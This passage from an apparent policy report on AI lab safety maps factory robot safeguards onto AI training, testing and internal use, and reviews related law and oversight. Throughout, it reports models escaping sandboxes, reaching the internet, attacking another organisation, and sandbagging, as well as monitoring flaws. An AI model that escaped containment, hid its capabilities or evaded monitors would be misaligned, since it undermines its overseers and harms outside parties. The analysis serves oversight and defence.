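| 1% | 0 | 100,100 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 100,100 | 110,000 | 48% |
| 1% | 2% | 100,100 | 210,000 | 32% |

These figures are hypothetical, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. If a catastrophe is bad enough, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it outweighs thousands of ordinary incidents. A 1% chance of catastrophe in laboratories would therefore make them the main concern, unless public use is about as likely to end in catastrophe. Public use is the main concern if the chance in laboratories is close to zero.

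Many of the reasons for fearing a catastrophe in a laboratory also apply after release. A model that could evade its developer's control might evade a customer's too. Some disasters are more likely to begin in the laboratory, because the developer runs every model first. A catastrophe that requires only a very capable model and a gap in its test environment could easily happen before release, while one that requires a malicious person with unusual skills is much more likely once a billion people have access.

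The 10,000 incidents do not include diffuse harms such as job losses and the erosion of trust, and counting these would also change the result. If they raised the ordinary harm from public use to 100,000 units, laboratories would account for more than half of the harm only if the chance of a laboratory catastrophe exceeded that of a public one by about one percentage point, rather than a tenth of a point.

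Experience so far cannot settle these probabilities. No AI catastrophe occurred in the four years from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to November 2026, but even a constant yearly chance of 53% would have left a one in 20 chance of four years without one. The record is therefore too short to distinguish 0.01% from 1%, although the choice between them changes the laboratories' share in the table from 10% to 91%. Smaller incidents and controlled experiments can provide better evidence, particularly on whether warning signs appear early enough to act on.

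## Safeguards for training, testing and internal use

A laboratory can make its own work safer without knowing whether most harm from AI arises before or after release. Most measures that protect people during non-routine work on robots have a rough counterpart in an AI laboratory. Developers have adopted several of these counterparts, mainly since the containment failures of 2026, but most of the evidence that they work comes from the developers themselves.

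### Testing isolation before a run

A worker who has locked out a machine tries to start it before touching it. AI laboratories can similarly try to get out of a test environment before putting a new model into it. Even a simple attempt, such as loading a public web page from inside, would probably have exposed the open connections in Irregular's tests. Finding a route like the one through OpenAI's package store takes a more determined attacker.

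OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes an offline environment for training and testing. OpenAI now uses its strongest models as attackers, and they escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program from the real one. They also found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate.

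Those discoveries show that the test is worth doing, but the environment may still be insecure. In September, OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI does not claim that its environments cannot be breached.

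Lockout is easier to prove effective than a software barrier because a machine without energy cannot start, however often someone presses the button. A search for gaps in software can miss one that exists. Suppose a model testing a training environment has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a certain gap on each try. After 1,000 tries, there is still a 37% chance that it has missed the gap. If a new model later looks for a way out 10,000 times during training, with the same chance each time, it will almost certainly find the gap. The new model may also be better at finding gaps than the models that tested its environment.

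A second barrier helps when a test misses something. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised program or service cannot by itself open a connection to the internet. Having no connection is safer still. If a mistaken setting can reopen a network filter, the filter is more like a push button, which OSHA does not accept as isolation, than a locked breaker.

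### Permissions in place of a speed limit

Factories slow a robot's arm when someone has to work beside it. A laboratory can instead limit what a model can access. A model that cannot delete data or start computing jobs will do less damage before anyone reacts, however fast it works. OpenAI reports it has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges", the permissions an account keeps even when no task needs them.

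Limits on what a system can do are hardest to maintain in internal use. A programmer can still teach a robot that is limited to 25 cm per second, but engineers have little use for a coding agent that can't access their company's code. Once a model has passed OpenAI's checks, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems.

Unlike robot speeds, permissions can also combine to create risks that none of them poses alone. Kwon and Casper argue that no single check captures the total risk when a model can direct other AI systems and change the code they depend on. For example, an agent that is only allowed to edit code can still delete data if another program automatically runs the edited code. Without a common limit like the one for robots, outsiders can't easily compare different laboratories' restrictions.

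### Why a hand-held switch suits a slow arm

An enabling device works because the robot arm moves slowly enough for a person to let go in time. AI agents give people much less time to react. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 automated actions, an average of roughly 290 an hour.

In August 2026 OpenAI set itself a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the work if they could not. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, the delays would allow this many actions:

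| Step | Time allowed | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches staff | 30 minutes | about 147 |
| Staff decide | 30 minutes | about 147 |
| Software halts the model | 35 seconds | about 3 |

Almost all the delay comes before anyone gives the order, so a faster switch would hardly help. Agents may also have acted much faster than the average in bursts.

Besides being fast, agents can be numerous and their actions hard to interpret. A worker with an enabling device watches one robot arm, whereas about 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI in July. The worker can also stop the arm by letting go in fright, without working out what went wrong. Someone watching an agent may have to read a long series of commands to tell an attack from an ordinary test, particularly if the test involves attacking something.

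Control Room shares one feature with the enabling device. It stops model output if it fails, just as a robot stops when the worker lets go of the device. OpenAI's system also now pauses work automatically when a research model reaches the internet, without waiting for a person to decide. This is more like a light curtain than a hand-held switch. An automatic pause suits dangers that software can recognise reliably, such as a forbidden connection, better than those that call for judgement, such as a misleading message to a colleague.

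### Who can stop the work

Under lockout, each worker keeps the key to a personal lock, so a manager in a hurry cannot simply restart the machine. The nearest equivalent in an AI laboratory would be someone outside the project who can stop a run and must agree before it restarts.

AI companies have made safety decisions only partly independent of their executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, advised OpenAI to remove this power from its leaders. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of the company's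 executives.

OpenAI's rule for alarms is stronger in one respect, because work stops unless staff can show that the alarm is false. In June 2026, by contrast, a run continued after an alarm because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. But under OpenAI's rule, the alert goes to the research team as well as the safety and security teams, so the people who want the results still take part in the decision.

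Making safety officers independent also has drawbacks. A repairer who locks out a machine knows the job and would personally suffer from a mistake. A safety officer outside the project may not understand the experiment, and the people most likely to be harmed are outside the company. The officer might also stop too much work if delays have no consequences for them, or too little if executives can dismiss them.

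### Tests before employees use a model

Factories run acceptance tests before production, and AI laboratories should likewise test a model before employees start to rely on it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview is an example, though it missed the most worrying behaviours. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the review included checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

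The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use begins. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's stated practice now largely matches the advice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and EconoTimes reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to each next stage. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

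OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should also have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

Delaney and colleagues explain what such a case should contain for internal use. It should cover the means, motive and opportunity of both a model that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses one. The argument that the model lacks the necessary capability becomes less reliable with every improvement in the model, while the argument that the controls would stop it holds up better if people regularly attack those controls. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, because a sufficiently capable model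 with wide access would have both the means and the opportunity.

They ask the company to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. This standard is practical, but it becomes looser as public models become more dangerous. It also works poorly for risks that depend on access to the company's own systems, since no public model has that access.

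An acceptance test also goes out of date when the machine changes, and internal models change often. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then gets new training, tools and tasks every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change seemed important. A checksum of a model's weights, like those used for a robot's safety settings, would detect new training but not new tools.

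Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report within 14 days if a change undermines the argument in the previous one, and one every three months regardless. A company would need a new report, for example, when it starts using a more capable model, removes safety features or adopts a training method that makes the model's goals harder to check.

### A register of protections that are off

Lockout guards against power coming back too early, but in an AI laboratory the danger is that a protection may stay off after the work that required it has ended. At Anthropic, a setting kept both blocking and logging switched off for contractors over eleven months. A register could record who switched off each protection, for which test and until when. If every entry expired automatically, as a permit to work does, someone would have to justify leaving the protection off.

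There is little public evidence that developers keep a complete register of this kind. The closest practice is OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused the research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could require auditable records of changes to internal systems.

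A register lists only the protections that somebody knows are off. During three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could cause the company's systems to misclassify an agent's activity and make monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The register would show such a protection as working. It would also be valuable to an attacker, so a company should restrict who can access it, including its own models.

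### Incident reports that count the runs

According to EconoTimes, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had allegedly escaped from test environments. The number alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI's containment is unusually poor or its search for failures unusually thorough, because the escape rate depends on how many runs there were. Eighty escapes would be a rate of one in 1,000 over 80,000 runs, but one in a million over 80 million.

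UK AISI and Anthropic have published the number of runs for some of their tests, but none of the legal reporting duties that Kwon and Casper describe requires this figure. Reports would also be more useful if they covered near misses, because another laboratory might then recognise in its own records the kind of warning signs that OpenAI missed before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The lawsuit also illustrates why companies may hesitate to count their failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that investigates its failures carefully may be producing evidence for its opponents. If reporting is voluntary, only careful companies take on this risk, which is a good reason to make the same reports compulsory for all.

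### Promises that companies can rewrite

OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the policy as a commitment to pause development at that level.

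The pause in reinforcement learning that followed was partial. It lasted two weeks, except for the largest planned run, and OpenAI continued training and testing on a smaller scale. Some work on Astra continued under the stricter rules. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had shown how urgent they were.

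OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Revising rules after learning how they work in practice is sensible, but a rule gives outsiders little assurance if the company can rewrite it just when it becomes restrictive.

The wider record gives this worry some support. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's two pauses later in 2026 show that a company may still stop alone just after an incident or after finding a gap, but not that it would stop for long if a competitor were about to overtake it.

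### What triggers a legal duty

A law that applies when a company sells a product may miss a model that the company only uses itself. The main rules differ in how far they avoid this problem:

| Rule | What brings internal use within it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting an AI system into service, including for the developer's own use | Assess and reduce systemic risks, if the model is powerful enough to pose them |
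| EU Code of Practice | Signing the code, for models that the Act covers | Manage risks over the model's whole life, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developing frontier models on a large scale | Publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of internal risks, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same, for models with a link to New York | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and register every two years |
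| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing, because it concerns planned releases | Give the government early access, voluntarily |

The European position is the hardest to interpret. The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a developer puts into service for its own use, but it covers general-purpose models only once the developer places them on the market. But a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper argued that this would cover most internal use, since a company normally has to connect a model to tools and software before staff can work with it. They also thought the exemption for scientific research should not apply to work on commercial models.

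Delaney and colleagues were more cautious in April, writing that the Act does not explicitly settle whether it covers internal use. OpenAI, which has a strong interest in the answer, takes a narrow view. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the European code and the Californian law, applies to its released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

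Even if the Act applies, the European AI Office may learn little about a model that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. Before then, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their safeguards when they decide to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defined "extensively" when Kwon and Casper examined them, so a company could run a model for months and call the work testing.

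The summaries to the state are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". They are confidential, and officials cannot easily check them because the company does not have to include the underlying test results. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safety framework, so the company must follow its own plan, but that plan can be weak. Both laws shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. California's law also protects employees who report dangers, but New York's has no such provision.

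Another problem is that a regulator normally needs to know that a law covers a company before it can demand information, but for a purely internal model, only the company may have the information that shows this. New York's register reduces this problem by identifying which developers to ask, although it does not reveal which models they use. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they are complying, according to Charnock and colleagues.

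The federal order of June 2026 does less about internal use. It calls for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). If a company never planned to release a model, there would be no release date to count back from. Employees might already have used other models for months before the government got access.

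### Evaluators inside laboratories

Outside evaluators have usually tested models over the internet, so they learn little about how a company's own staff use those models. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic over three weeks in March 2026. The flaw it found is good evidence for the approach, because a remote test would probably have missed it.

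The second assessment, at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, showed the limits of a short visit. In their six days, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to stay at the company permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Serious problems that managers left unsolved would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to the government. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

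Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to permanent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. These are promises by executives, and an evaluator's value depends on details such as who can end the arrangement and who controls the report.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

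Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside tests for frontier laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, partly overlaps with his proposals. It calls on governments to set safety and security requirements, support independent assessments and help pace development.

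The wait applies to the step where mistakes could compound, when one model starts to shape its successor. It would delay research by less than its full length, because the laboratory could continue with its older model. If the stronger model made research 1.5 times as fast, 90 days of work with the older model would take 60 days with the stronger one, so the laboratory would lose 30 days. If the stronger model doubled the pace, the laboratory would lose 45 days.

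A wait of 60 to 90 days would achieve little unless someone searched the records promptly, since Anthropic took up to seven months to find some of its break-ins. The wait would also not stop a model from escaping during the safety tests themselves. Proving before the run that the model is isolated would protect against that more directly.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example by burdening their smaller competitors. The charge is plausible for the assessments and audits. Anthropic has already agreed to some of them, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily absorb their fixed costs.

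It is less convincing when applied to the wait, which would slow the companies with the strongest models and give others time to catch up. Amodei's interest in the rules is a reason to examine their details closely, especially which companies they cover, but it isn't evidence about whether the rules would reduce the risk.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors, although the figure varies widely between tasks. With a fixed number of chips, this would mean about 17% less monitored work. OpenAI also reports that its stronger isolation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These are large burdens for a frontier laboratory, but some safeguards are much less demanding. Checking for an open internet connection before a test takes minutes, and a register of disabled protections needs little computing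 power. The objection that safeguards are too burdensome therefore applies mainly to continuous monitoring, rebuilding the test environment and waiting.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty because there are good reasons both for and against it. Evaluators inside a company could overhear plans or learn methods that would help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned computers, limits on what evaluators take away, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined. Delaney and colleagues would put information about defences against disloyal employees in a confidential annex for regulators, since publishing it could help such employees. But each redaction makes it harder for the public to judge whether a company is safe.

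Safeguards can delay safety research as well. Researchers who study how a model might deceive people or resist control need to run capable models, sometimes with protections off, so a pause also stops their work. OpenAI has tried to limit this delay by moving safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. Evaluators are also scarce, so an organisation that sends its staff into a laboratory may have fewer people for its own research or for tests before release.

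Exempting safety research from the rules would shorten these delays, but it would also exempt some of the most dangerous work. The models that broke into other organisations were taking part in safety tests. Giving such tests priority for secure computers and staff seems better than running them with weaker protection.
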